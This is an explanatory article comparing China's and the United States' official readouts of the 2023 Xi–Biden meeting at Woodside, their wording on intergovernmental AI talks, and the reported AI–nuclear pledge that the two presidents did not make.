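# China's official readout of the 2023 Xi–Biden meeting at Woodside and the agreement on AI talks

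## The meeting and the two separate accounts of it

Xi Jinping, the president of China, and Joe Biden, then the president of the United States, met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, California. They met for about four hours and agreed, among other things, that their governments would hold talks on artificial intelligence (AI). The presidents issued no joint text. Each government wrote its own summary of the meeting, known as a readout, and the two readouts describe the AI talks in different words. Readers can only infer what the presidents agreed about AI from those readouts, officials' comments to reporters at the time, and the governments' later actions.

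### The day at Filoli

Xi had come to California for the yearly leaders' meeting of APEC, a forum of Pacific Rim economies, but his meeting with Biden was a separate event. According to *Wang Yi Speaks to the Press about the Summit Meeting* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Foreign Minister Wang Yi stressed to reporters that Biden had invited Xi to a standalone meeting.

The two men had last met in person a year earlier, in Bali, Indonesia. That meeting had also led to talk of a calmer relationship, but this stalled within months, after the United States found a Chinese balloon over its territory. By the autumn of 2023 the two militaries had almost no contact.

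American officials kept expectations low before the meeting. "We're not talking about a long list of outcomes or deliverables," one of them told reporters on 9 November, in a call the White House released as *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials* (2023). When a Reuters reporter asked whether fentanyl, AI and Americans detained in China would come up, the official said all three might.

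A few journalists travelled with Biden and sent notes to the rest of the press. Those by Alex Gangitano of The Hill, in *Pool Reports of November 15, 2023* (Gangitano, 2023), give times for most of what happened that day. Xi's car pulled up at 11:15 a.m. The presidents sat down across a long table with twelve officials each, and both spoke for about three minutes before the press had to leave. According to the White House's *Remarks Prior to a Meeting With President Xi Jinping of China* (2023), Biden named AI, along with climate change and counternarcotics, among the global challenges that "demand our joint efforts". Xi spoke about the general direction of the relationship and did not mention AI.

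The American delegation included Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, whose department administers the restrictions on chip sales to China. Nobody on either delegation list had a title that referred to science or technology.

This large session ended at 1:35 p.m. A working lunch followed, with only two officials on each side. Secretary of State Antony Blinken and National Security Adviser Jake Sullivan attended for the United States, and Wang Yi and Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's top leadership body, attended for China. The programme ended with a short walk in the garden by the two presidents at about 3:20. Both governments put the length of the meeting at about four hours, which fits the whole visit, including lunch, the walk and the gaps between them. The session with the full delegations took a little over two hours and covered many subjects besides AI.

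### Three announced results

Biden held a news conference at Filoli at 5:20 that afternoon, without Xi. The Washington Times (2023) pointed out that this was unusual after a meeting of two leaders, as was the lack of a joint statement. Biden announced three results, which the White House transcript, *The President's News Conference in Woodside, California* (2023), preserves as he gave them:

- The two countries would restart cooperation against illegal drugs. The main American aim was to cut the flow from China of the chemicals and pill presses that drug makers use to produce fentanyl, a synthetic opioid.
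- Their armed forces would resume direct contact. Biden called this "critically important", on the grounds that silence between militaries is how accidents happen.
- American and Chinese experts would meet "to discuss risk and safety issues associated with artificial intelligence".

An hour before the news conference, a senior American official briefed the travelling reporters anonymously. On drugs, the official described a plan under which China would go after specific companies that make fentanyl ingredients. On military contacts, there were three channels: defence policy talks, contacts between senior commanders, and contacts between the people who operate ships. The official had much less to offer on AI, and spoke of "early stages mechanisms". According to Gangitano's notes, the official said the subject was "not yet ready for a declaration" by the two leaders and would need more serious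 work first.

No official gave a date for the AI talks or said who would lead them or what they would cover. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a think tank, called the AI result "a modest deliverable" and noted that its form and substance remained unclear. That seems right, since the presidents had publicly settled very little beyond agreeing to hold the talks.

Wang Yi counted more than 20 results in fields from agriculture to disability issues, including government talks on AI, while Biden named three. Wang also said that some of the 20 had been in place before the presidents met. The two counts do not contradict each other, because Biden picked the items that mattered most to an American audience and Wang listed nearly everything that officials had worked out over several months.

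### AI policy in both capitals that autumn

About two weeks before the agreement, on 30 October 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Among other things, it required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report the results of safety tests to the government.

The Biden administration agreed to discuss the risks or uses of AI with China while it was trying to limit China's access to the technology. In October 2023 it had tightened its export controls, which restrict sales to China of the advanced chips used to train large AI models and of the equipment for making those chips. Xi objected to the controls at Woodside, and Biden answered that the United States would keep protecting technologies that matter to its security.

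China had also set out its position in October, when Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for governing AI worldwide. The initiative supports international work on safety, but it also asserts that every country has an equal right to develop AI and opposes technological barriers between countries. The last two points are almost certainly a reply to the export controls.

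At the start of November, China and the United States both signed a declaration on the risks of advanced AI at the AI Safety Summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park. More than two dozen countries signed it. The Woodside agreement was meant to create a direct channel between Washington and Beijing, which the declaration had not done.

In the days before the meeting, press reports citing unnamed sources said that the presidents would make a pledge about autonomous weapons and nuclear command and control. Neither government announced such a pledge at Woodside. Nuclear command and control means the people, procedures and systems through which a state decides on, orders and carries out the use of nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons can select and attack targets without further human action, though states define the term differently.

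### Four documents in place of a joint statement

VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, reported that both sides had made clear before the meeting that they would not issue a joint statement. Ryan Hass, who directs the Brookings Institution's China centre, described how the practice had changed in the institution's podcast *What Beijing got from the Trump-Xi summit* (2026). From 1972 to 1982 the two countries negotiated joint communiqués, which still form the basis of the relationship. They then issued joint statements, which diplomats negotiated "meticulously, painfully". Around the end of Barack Obama's first term, the governments moved to separate but coordinated fact sheets. By the summit of May 2026, in Hass's view, these were "just separate".

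For Woodside, four official documents do most of the work:

- The Chinese readout is China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023). The English text carries the date 16 November and the time 13:04. If that is Beijing time, it was still the evening of 15 November in California.
- Wang Yi's remarks to the press came out about an hour later, on the same ministry's website. They take the form of answers to five questions.
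- The White House readout is the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), with the date 15 November.
- The transcript of Biden's news conference records what he said word for word, slips included.

American officials call the meeting "Woodside" and Chinese officials call it "San Francisco", so a reader who searches for only one name may miss the other government's account.

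The two readouts share some text. Both contain an identical sentence about working together on the climate crisis "in this critical decade". Both also list the same seven principles for the relationship, in a slightly different order, including preventing conflict and upholding the UN Charter. Diplomats must have agreed on these passages in advance. On Hass's scale, then, Woodside was still closer to "separate but coordinated" than to "just separate", although each government wrote the rest of its readout alone.

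### What a readout is, and how far to trust one

A readout is a government's own published summary of a meeting. It is not a transcript, and the other government does not have to approve it. The president's staff write the American readout, and the Foreign Ministry issues the Chinese one.

In the WEMU radio interview *Yale's Susan Thornton on Chinese President Xi Jinping's warnings about Taiwan* (2026), Susan Thornton, a former US assistant secretary of state for East Asia, described how officials from both sides usually prepare for a meeting between the presidents. They hold talks beforehand to settle what the presidents will discuss and what they will try to present as the outcome. A readout therefore reflects weeks of planning as well as what was said in the meeting.

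The Chinese readout is a better guide to Xi's position than to Biden's. Jonathan Czin, who staffed such meetings on the National Security Council, said on the Brookings Institution podcast that Xi speaks from a tight script, so published accounts of his remarks can track them closely, though not completely. *Tale of Two Readouts* (2024), a commentary in China-US Focus, compared the two governments' summaries of a phone call between the presidents in April 2024. It found that Chinese officials had combined Biden's remarks in a way that made him sound more like their own ministry than like the State Department.

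According to The National Interest's *The Joe Biden-Xi Jinping Summit*, China's first Chinese-language readout of the Woodside meeting mentioned American assurances, such as not seeking a new Cold War, only as something Biden had offered in Bali the year before. In the English version that followed, Biden "reaffirmed" them at Woodside. The White House readout omits them. Nobody has explained the discrepancy, and it is a good reason not to rely too heavily on a single phrase in one language.

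Analysts disagree about who the readouts were written for. The National Interest argued that Biden's staff wanted to show Congress toughness, while Xi was addressing the world, especially poorer countries. China-US Focus described the readouts of the 2024 call as written for "the home team" on both sides. Thornton gave a similar explanation for China's regular warnings about Taiwan. These are guesses about motive, and they can all be partly true. The texts themselves support a simpler conclusion, that each government gave the most room to the subjects it wanted to be seen raising.

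Both readouts can be accurate and still differ. A two-page summary of four hours of talks has to omit most of what was said, and each government omitted different things. The White House readout reports that Biden raised human rights in Xinjiang, Tibet and Hong Kong, a subject missing from the Chinese one. The White House also reported what Biden said about the war in Ukraine, while the Chinese readout does not mention Ukraine. Wang Yi told reporters the same day that the presidents had discussed the "Ukraine crisis", so China left the exchange out of its main summary without denying that it took place.

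A readout's silence on a point is therefore only weak evidence that nobody raised it. Agreement between the two readouts is much more reliable evidence of what was said, because neither government has a reason to let the other misreport its statements.

Neither text is legally binding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Coordination, Reporting and Publication of International Agreements* (2023), which the State Department revised six weeks before the meeting, sets out the American criteria for a binding agreement. Such an agreement must have at least two parties who intend to be legally bound, the undertaking must be significant, and the terms must be precise enough to judge whether a party has kept them. A summary written by one government fails the first criterion because it has only one party. The promise to hold talks at some point on a broad subject is probably too vague to meet the requirement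 for precise terms.

The same rules allow binding oral agreements, which officials must then put in writing. Two presidents could therefore, in principle, bind their countries orally, but there is no sign that either meant to do so at Filoli.

The word "agreed" can mislead here. The U.S. government, in *Information Provided by the United States of America on its Practice*, told the UN's International Law Commission that it avoids "agree" and "agreement" in non-binding documents with other states because those words suggest legal force. A readout is not a document between states, and press officers use "agreed" there in its everyday sense. The agreement on AI talks was of that everyday kind, a political promise that either government could have broken without breaking any law.

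Both readouts, Wang's remarks and Biden's news conference all record the AI talks, so there is no doubt that the presidents agreed to hold them. The purpose of the talks is less clear, because the sentence on AI is not among the passages the two governments wrote jointly.

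## What the Chinese and American texts say about AI

The Chinese readout mentions AI four times, while the White House readout covers it in a single sentence. That sentence states that the talks are meant to address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety. The Chinese readout presents AI as a field for cooperation and does not state a purpose for the talks. Its English version does not contain the words "risk" or "safety" anywhere. Neither readout includes a pledge about AI and nuclear weapons.

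### Four mentions in the Chinese readout

Xi described the future relationship as resting on five "pillars": a correct view of each other, the management of disagreements, cooperation that benefits both sides, the responsibilities of major countries, and exchanges between ordinary people. He brought up AI only under cooperation. The readout from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs mentions AI in this order:

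1. Xi names AI and climate change as "emerging areas" in which the two countries have common interests. His "traditional areas" are the economy, trade and agriculture.
2. Later in the same paragraph, Xi calls for cooperation on drugs, judicial and police matters, AI, and science and technology.
3. Biden says the United States is ready to "strengthen cooperation" on climate change, drugs and AI.
4. The presidents agree to promote dialogue and cooperation in various areas, "including China-U.S. government talks on AI".

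Xi could have raised AI under either of two other topics. On disagreements, he asked for more communication and for calm handling of accidents, and a leader who thought of AI mainly as a danger might have mentioned it there. On responsibilities, he asked both countries to keep their "initiatives" open to each other. He may have had in mind the AI governance initiative he had announced a month earlier, but he did not name it.

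The sentence about Biden is the easiest to check, because he spoke in public that day. He told reporters that experts would meet to discuss risk and safety. The ministry's summary mentions only that he wanted cooperation on AI. That is not false, but it omits why he wanted the talks.

The readout lists the AI talks first among the meeting's results, ahead of the working group on drugs and the military channels. The ministry gave no purpose for any of these. It attached no condition to the AI talks, but said the military contacts would resume "on the basis of equality and respect".

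### The Chinese original

*习近平主席同美国总统拜登举行中美元首会晤* ("President Xi Jinping holds a summit with US President Biden") (译之有道, 2023) contains the full Chinese readout and appears on a site that posts official texts beside their translations. The readout's phrase on AI is 建立人工智能政府间对话, or "establish an intergovernmental dialogue on AI".

The official English sentence leaves out "establish", so a reader of the English alone could suppose that AI talks already existed and that the presidents had agreed to strengthen them. The Chinese text makes clear that the talks were new, as does *Xi, Biden agree to establish China-U.S. gov't talks on AI* (2023), a two-sentence item from Xinhua, China's state news agency. The item is timed 08:32 on 16 November. If that is Beijing time, China announced the AI talks about 45 minutes before Biden's news conference began. Beijing evidently thought the talks worth a separate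 announcement, though the item does not give their purpose either.

The difference between "talks" and "dialogue" does not matter. Both translate the Chinese word 对话 (*duihua*), and the ministry's translators used both in one sentence, which says the presidents agreed to strengthen "dialogue and cooperation", including government "talks" on AI. Manoj Kewalramani, who writes a newsletter about the Communist Party's main newspaper, used "intergovernmental dialogue" in his translation, which appeared in ChinaTalk's *Seeing Xi + APEC Readout Deep Read*.

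The English wording matters mainly to people who compare documents across years. The Chinese label used in 2023 already meant "intergovernmental dialogue". After President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the official English headline was Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Someone who read only the English texts might conclude that the governments had changed the type of arrangement.

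The White House also wrote "government talks", with the two countries' names in the opposite order. Officials had probably agreed on an English label, but they did not write a shared sentence containing it.

Xinhua also published a shorter Chinese version of the readout, by its reporters Liu and Tan. This version omits Biden's remarks and so mentions AI three times instead of four. Its handling of the American assurances from Bali fits The National Interest's description of the first Chinese readout. If the shorter text came first, officials later revised what they reported about Biden but kept the clause on the AI talks, which is identical in both versions.

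### Where Wang Yi placed the talks

In remarks to reporters published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, Wang Yi grouped the results of the meeting by subject. He mentioned the AI talks under "global governance", in one short sentence after a long passage on climate. The defence channels and the working group on drugs came under "military, security and law enforcement".

Under "dialogue and cooperation" he listed consultations on export controls and on extending the two countries' science and technology agreement. That would have been an obvious place for the AI talks if Chinese officials had thought of them chiefly as a way to gain access to American technology.

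Late the same evening, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reissued the list in *Wang Yi Gives a Readout on the Common Understandings and Outcomes* (2023). The revised list added sports to the planned exchanges but kept the AI talks under global governance, so that placement was probably not a mistake.

Wang also came closer than the readout to treating AI as a problem. He said the presidents had discussed how to address "global challenges" including AI, climate change, the Palestinian-Israeli conflict and the Ukraine crisis. Chinese officials therefore did not speak of AI only as an opportunity. When Xi met Biden in Lima a year later, he also listed climate change and AI as global challenges that required the two countries to cooperate, according to the Xinhua report by Han and Yang.

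At the end of the trip, Wang briefed the Chinese reporters who had travelled with Xi. According to Xinhua's Chinese-language account (2023), he put the AI dialogue first among the results and said that it responded to "the expectations of the international community" (响应国际社会的期待). This was the closest Chinese officials came at the time to giving a reason for the talks, and it explains who wanted them but not their purpose. Many of those expectations concerned safety, as the Bletchley Park declaration had shown, but Wang did not make that connection.

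### The single sentence in the White House readout

The White House readout covers AI in a one-sentence paragraph between passages on military contacts and regional conflicts. It says the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" and to improve AI safety through government talks.

The American sentence mainly says that Xi and Biden shared a view about AI risk, and it mentions the talks at the end as the means of acting on that view. The Chinese readout presents the talks themselves as the result and mentions no shared view. The American wording therefore commits Xi to more on substance, while the Chinese wording is firmer about setting up the talks. The American text is also narrower, because it refers to advanced systems and the Chinese text refers to AI in general.

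| Text | Verb | Object | Purpose | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese readout, English | "agreed to promote and strengthen" | dialogue and cooperation, including government talks on AI | none | first in the list of results |
| Chinese readout, Chinese | 建立, "establish" | intergovernmental dialogue on AI | none | first in the list of results |
| Wang Yi's remarks | "agreed to establish" | government talks on AI | none | global governance, after climate |
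| White House readout | "affirmed the need" | action on AI through government talks | address the risks of advanced AI systems and improve AI safety | own paragraph, after military contacts |

The choice of verbs doesn't show much, because American officials changed theirs when they described Woodside again. In the White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), from 13 May, the two leaders had "noted" the need to address AI risks and improve safety. Two days later, in the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024), they had "affirmed" the need to bring government experts together to address the risks. Every version mentioned risk, which suggests that it was the part American officials cared about.

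After the summit, National Security Council spokesman John Kirby said that the two teams would start working on AI, "particularly in the national security realm", in a clip from Grabien's *Kirby Says Biden Stands by Calling Xi Jinping a Dictator*. Kirby therefore connected the talks with security, while Wang kept them separate from the military and security results.

Kirby did not explain the phrase, which could refer to military uses of AI, or to criminals and terrorists using AI models to build weapons or attack computer networks. Sourabh Gupta of the Institute for China-America Studies used similar language in *Biden-Xi Woodside Summit and the Slow Rehabilitation of US-PRC Ties* (2024), counting "addressing the national security harms" of AI among the summit's modest results. The White House readout's sentence on AI doesn't mention armed forces or national security. It comes after the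 paragraph on military contacts, in a paragraph of its own.

### Two accounts of the technology restrictions

Each government also reported the argument over technology restrictions, and each gave only its own president's side of it.

According to the Chinese readout, Xi said that American export controls, investment screening and unilateral sanctions "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". He described the stifling of Chinese technology as an attempt to contain the country's development and deprive its people of their right to develop. He then asked the United States to lift its unilateral sanctions and treat Chinese businesses fairly. Xi thus objected to three kinds of measure but explicitly asked for the removal of only one. In *Three Takeaways From the Biden-Xi Meeting* (Huang, Kardon and Sheehan, 2023), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, the economist Yukon Huang wrote that Xi had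 pressed Biden to lift export controls on sensitive equipment. Xi may well have wanted that, but he does not ask for it outright in the readout.

In the White House readout, Biden said the United States would continue to stop others from using advanced American technologies to undermine its national security, "without unduly limiting trade and investment". The readout does not mention Xi's complaint. Xi had little reason to expect a concession, since a senior official on the press call before the summit had listed the updated chip controls among the steps the administration had taken while "not stepping back from our interests and values", according to the White House transcript.

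The Chinese readout omits Biden's defence of the restrictions and instead reports an assurance from him that the United States "does not seek to contain or suppress China's development". In Chinese, this assurance contains the same two verbs as Xi's accusation, 打压 ("suppress") and 遏制 ("contain"). The English translation makes the repetition less obvious by rendering 打压 as "stifling" in Xi's sentence and "suppress" in Biden's. Chinese readers therefore see Biden disavow exactly what Xi accuses the United States of doing. This could help Beijing present any later restriction as a broken promise, whether or not the drafters intended this.

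Kewalramani found the same divide when he compared the readouts for ChinaTalk. Biden presented the restrictions as necessary for security, and Xi did not accept that they were about American security.

On the same day that the White House spoke of the risks of advanced AI systems, Wang Yi used the word "risk" to describe American policy. Western governments describe their efforts to depend less on China in sensitive industries as "de-risking". Wang reported Xi's view that attempts to suppress China's economy, trade and technology "are creating risks instead of 'de-risking'", and that these measures had become the biggest risk of all.

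In their lists of routine consultations, the White House included talks on "export control enforcement", while Wang included talks on "export control". Wang's broader phrase leaves room to argue about whether the rules should exist, as well as how officials apply them. Neither government connected the AI talks with export controls or the consultations on them.

### Why the wording differs

In the commentary by Huang and colleagues, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called the Chinese statement "more vague" than the American one. He pointed out that it listed AI among subjects, such as drugs, on which the governments should cooperate through new or existing channels.

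Sheehan also described a problem inside the Chinese government that may help explain the vagueness, though he did not make this link himself. The Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator, was the lead author of Xi's initiative on AI governance, but the Ministry of Science and Technology led the Chinese delegation to Bletchley Park. China's leaders had sent mixed messages about which agency would represent the country abroad on AI. If nobody had settled who would run the talks, the readout's drafters had a good reason to leave the subject open.

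Another explanation is that Beijing wanted cooperation and access to American technology and markets, and was less interested in safety. This is more convincing as an account of China's general aims than of the AI talks. Xi raised AI under mutually beneficial cooperation, next to science and technology, and Huang noted that Xi also asked for closer financial and investment links. China attached conditions to the military contacts and, in Wang's later briefing, to the cooperation on drugs, which depended on the United States lifting sanctions on a Chinese institution. It attached none to the AI talks, which suggests that it was happy to have them. But Wang listed the talks under global governance, which counts against the idea that they were about trade, and none of the official Chinese texts asks for chips or market access through them.

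Cooperation on AI need not mean commerce. Researchers at Tsinghua University in Beijing argued that talks would be most fruitful on matters such as the social problems AI creates and its use against crime and terrorism. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, published their article in translation as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Its introduction describes the Woodside agreement as covering both AI risks and possible areas of collaboration. This description combines the emphases of the two readouts, but neither government had published the agreement in those words. Jordan Schneider, who runs ChinaTalk, doubted that Xi wanted substantive cooperation on any big issue and was "pretty pessimistic" about the AI talks.

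Another, simpler explanation, which has good evidence behind it, is that short lists leave things out. The morning after the summit, Kirby told an interviewer only that there were "agreements to work together on artificial intelligence", according to the transcript in NPR's *NSC spokesperson John Kirby says Biden-Xi meeting 'very productive'*. He did not mention risk or safety, although the White House had used both words in writing the day before. A report can even omit the AI talks altogether without implying that China had cancelled them. Xinhua's *Chinese FM expounds on China-U.S. summit* (2023), an English report of Wang's end-of-trip briefing, does not mention them, even though Wang had put them first.

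Brevity can't be the whole explanation, however, because a phrase such as "on AI safety" would have barely lengthened the Chinese readout. The ministry did include the goals of the climate cooperation, in much the same words as the White House, but the two governments had already negotiated a joint statement on climate, so their drafters could copy agreed language. They had no such language on AI, so the Americans probably wrote in the purpose they wanted, and the Chinese had no particular reason to adopt it. Biden may also have had a political reason to be specific, since The Washington Times (2023) reported the next day that critics were warning him not to trust Beijing on AI.

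The White House sentence is good evidence that Biden wanted the talks to be about risk and safety, but weaker evidence that Xi accepted this purpose, because only the American text attributes that view to him. Xi could have accepted it without conceding much, since China had already signed the Bletchley Park declaration. Its omission from the Chinese readout does not show that he refused.

Whatever the reason for its wording, China had published nothing that confined the talks to risk and safety, so its diplomats could raise other subjects without contradicting their government's account. They did so when the talks opened in Geneva in May 2024. Keaten and Chan's *In first AI dialogue, US cites misuse of AI by China* reports that the American delegation raised China's misuse of AI and the Chinese delegation complained about American restrictions.

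## The reported pledge on AI and nuclear weapons that was not made

Four days before the summit, Patrick, Magnier and Wang reported in *Biden, Xi set to pledge ban on AI in autonomous weapons*, an exclusive for the Hong Kong newspaper South China Morning Post, that the presidents were "poised to pledge a ban" on the use of AI in "autonomous weaponry, such as drones", and in "the control and deployment of nuclear ...". Such a pledge would have gone much further than an agreement to hold talks. The reporters expected the presidents to announce it at Woodside. They credited two sources "familiar with the matter", without giving their names, jobs or nationalities.

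Xi and Biden announced no such pledge at Woodside. A year later, in Lima, both governments published a sentence about human control of nuclear weapons, but it covers much less than the ban the newspaper described.

### An easy promise and a hard one

The two halves of the reported ban would have been very different to negotiate.

A ban on AI in autonomous weapons would have restricted weapons that both militaries were already building. Mark MacCarthy of the Brookings Institution told the news site Semafor, in *U.S. and China will likely set up a channel for talks* (2023), that autonomous drones had long been part of both arsenals. He doubted that either country would back off just because AI now powered some of them.

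The United States was also promoting voluntary norms for military AI rather than binding limits. In February 2023 the State Department had introduced the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which any country could endorse. According to Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023), this approach was meant to fend off calls for a binding ban on "killer robots" and leave the United States and its allies room to explore "responsible" uses. By the time of the summit, 45 other countries had endorsed the declaration, but China had not.

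China says it supports a ban on autonomous weapons, but it defines them very narrowly. As Breaking Defense explained, the Chinese definition covers only systems that have no human oversight and can't be shut off once running. Almost no military would want such a weapon, so China could support a ban on them without giving up much. Breaking Defense gives the example of an ordinary military drone, which would fall outside the definition as long as an operator could recall it.

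The nuclear half of the reported pledge looked far more achievable. Joe Wang, a former State Department and National Security Council official, called it "the lowest-hanging fruit" and said "even the craziest dictator" could probably agree to it. Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund think tank told Breaking Defense that the White House was interested in engaging China on limiting AI in nuclear command and control. China had already listed strategic miscalculation and the escalation of conflicts among the risks of military AI in a 2021 position paper, quoted in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026).

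Carnegie's Matt Sheehan told Semafor that a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons would be significant, partly because of past US attempts to discuss military AI with China. He had heard that American diplomats had proposed such talks at various times and felt that the Chinese side was not seriously engaging.

### Warnings in the days before the summit

Other reporting that week pointed to a smaller result, and so did what officials said on the record.

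On the White House preview call of 9 November, officials said only that AI might come up. The call took place two days before the newspaper's report, so they were not reacting to it. In the White House transcript, the examples they gave of shared global problems were climate change and drugs. One official also mentioned that the two governments had recently begun working-level consultations on arms control, so there was already another channel for nuclear questions.

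On Monday 13 November, reporters asked Matt Murray, the State Department's senior official for APEC, about AI. According to Breaking Defense, he said he did not expect an "agreement". Murray was responsible for the wider APEC gathering, not the presidents' meeting, so he may not have known every detail of the plans for Filoli. But he spoke under his own name, unlike the newspaper's two sources.

Bill Bishop, who writes the China newsletter Sinocism, was blunter about the newspaper's story, writing "I would be shocked if they go so far as a pledge" in *Xi-Biden meeting expectations and propaganda preparations; Xi speeches to PLA* (2023). He had heard of a possible working group on AI, which the Chinese side also wanted to use "to complain about tech controls".

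On 14 November Semafor reported that the two countries would probably set up a formal channel for talks on AI. Its sources expected either "track 1" talks, between officials, or "track 1.5" talks, which mix officials with outside experts.

Bishop and Semafor also relied on unnamed sources, so before the summit readers had no strong reason to trust those sources over the newspaper's. What happened was closer to what Bishop and Semafor had reported, including the Chinese complaints about American restrictions once the talks opened.

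### No pledge at Woodside

Neither readout contains either part of the pledge, and Biden didn't mention it at his news conference. He described the summit's results as steps towards working out what was useful, dangerous or acceptable, which a ban would already have partly settled.

The senior official said that afternoon that AI was "not yet ready for a declaration", which also suggests that no pledge had been ready four days earlier, unless the governments dropped it at the last moment.

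The presidents may have discussed AI and nuclear weapons even though the readouts do not mention the subject. The omission is much stronger evidence that they did not reach an agreement on it, because Biden had only three results to announce and good reason to add a fourth.

In Lima in November 2024, a reporter asked Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, whether China's position on human control over the use of nuclear weapons had changed. "We did not have this agreement at Woodside," Sullivan replied, according to the White House transcript. "We had this agreement today." His answer rules out a private pledge in 2023 that the presidents left out of their readouts.

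### Why the newspaper expected one

The simplest explanation is that the report was wrong, and for autonomous weapons that is probably correct. There is no sign that either government was seeking a ban that would cover ordinary military drones, and the United States was recruiting countries to a declaration designed to avoid such bans. China had just abstained on a UN General Assembly resolution that only requested a report on autonomous weapons. The United States voted for the resolution, which passed by 164 votes to five.

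A source may have meant something weaker than what the newspaper printed. A Chinese official could have talked sincerely about banning autonomous weapons, as China narrowly defines them, and a reporter could have added drones as an example. This is speculation, since nobody knows whether either source was Chinese.

The word "ban" was doubtful in any case. Breaking Defense found no sign that either country would accept a binding limit on its military use of AI, and noted that American law arguably prevents a president from making such a commitment without Congress. Presidents can still make non-binding political promises, so this casts doubt on the newspaper's wording more than on the possibility of a pledge. Patrick and colleagues also described other measures in strong terms. They called the voluntary Political Declaration a "legal and diplomatic framework", and wrote that Biden's executive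 order required federal certification of advanced AI products, although it mainly required developers to report safety test results. They could easily have called a non-binding statement of principle a ban too.

A better explanation for the nuclear half is that the sources described a commitment the Americans wanted and the Chinese had not accepted. The United States had already made that commitment with Britain and France, and Glaser had said before the summit that the White House wanted to raise the subject with China. Sullivan's answer in Lima fits this explanation. When the reporter asked whether China had moved, he contrasted the two summits and told the press to "fill in the gaps". He seems to have meant yes but not wanted to embarrass the Chinese.

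The history of the Political Declaration shows how hard it was to win support for even this modest promise. The February version included the American, British and French commitment to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. The United States then removed the sentence. Bonnie Jenkins, the State Department official who had introduced the declaration, explained why on 13 November, two days before Woodside. She said many governments had welcomed the sentence, but the link between AI and nuclear weapons needed "much more discussion", and she did not want it to deter countries that might otherwise endorse the text.

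The deletion shows that American diplomats had just failed to persuade a friendlier group of countries to accept the sentence, which makes it less likely that they had already agreed on it with China. It is not direct evidence of Beijing's view, because Jenkins did not name the governments that had objected and China was not among the countries endorsing the declaration. Nor did it mean that Washington had abandoned its own commitment.

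The sources may also have mistaken a topic of discussion for an agreed result. Patrick and colleagues reported that the dangers of AI would be a major focus of the meeting, and Chinese officials were willing to discuss military AI. Liu Pengyu, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, told Semafor that China wanted to work with all parties to "properly cope with the risks and challenges" of military AI. Someone who had seen both issues on a list of subjects for the new talks could have taken them for terms of an agreement.

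Public evidence doesn't show which of these last two explanations is right. In both, officials were thinking about AI and nuclear weapons but had not agreed on anything. The explanations differ on whether the Americans had proposed a sentence to the Chinese before Woodside and how China replied. China may have refused it, asked for more time, or never received a formal proposal. Only the negotiators' drafts or the two sources themselves could settle that.

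### China declines the Seoul text

The question came up again in September 2024, at a summit in Seoul on the responsible military use of AI. Nearly 100 countries took part, including China and the United States. According to AFP's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024), the meeting adopted a "Blueprint for Action" which said it was essential to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions" concerning the use of nuclear weapons. This wording is very close to the sentence the United States had removed from its declaration the year before.

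China did not sign, and its reason is unclear. Its embassy in Seoul did not immediately respond to AFP's request for comment. China may have objected to the forum itself or to something other than the nuclear passage, since the document also said military AI should be "ethical and human-centric" and comply with national and international law. Tong Zhao, a Carnegie scholar, had told Breaking Defense the year before that China often resists endorsing "responsible" military practices, on the grounds that the word is politically charged and has no objective meaning.

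The AFP headline, like the 2023 newspaper report, overstates what was agreed. A requirement for human control is not a ban on AI, and the Seoul text was not legally binding and set no penalties.

### The sentence both governments published in Lima

Two months later China accepted a shorter version. Xi and Biden met in Lima on 16 November 2024, alongside the APEC summit, and both governments reported that the presidents supported "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The American readout used the verb "affirmed" and the Chinese one used "stressed", but the rest of the sentence is the same in both English texts, so diplomats had almost certainly agreed on it beforehand.

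Connecticut Public's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024), an NPR report, called it the first time China had made this statement. Sullivan was slightly more careful, saying it was the first time the United States and China had made it. When a reporter brought up China's refusal in Seoul, he declined to explain the change and said the Chinese would have to speak for themselves.

The rest of what the two governments published about AI that day differs in ways that will be familiar from Woodside. Pekingnology's *Chinese, U.S. readouts of Xi-Biden meeting in Lima* (2024), a newsletter post, prints the two texts one after the other:

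- In the American text, the presidents affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and improve AI safety, as well as to cooperate internationally and promote AI for good. The Chinese text has the cooperation and the promotion of AI for good, and leaves out risk and safety.
- The American text adds that the presidents stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The Chinese text has no equivalent. Zhao's point about the word "responsible" may explain this, though the Chinese drafters could have kept "prudent" and didn't.
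- Looking back over the year since Woodside, the American text lists progress on "artificial intelligence-related risks", and the Chinese text lists progress on "AI".

China was therefore willing to publish the sentence about nuclear weapons, and so accept one specific danger of AI, while still omitting the more general American language about risk. This makes it harder to argue that Beijing avoided all talk of AI's dangers.

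Neither government's nuclear sentence mentions AI. The link to AI comes from the surrounding paragraph and from Sullivan, who described the sentence to reporters as a statement about "the intersection of artificial intelligence and nuclear doctrine". He also told them that it would be "stated as an agreement in our readout", but the White House readout does not call it an agreement.

### How much less it covers than the reported ban

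| Text | What it covers | China's position |
|---|---|---|
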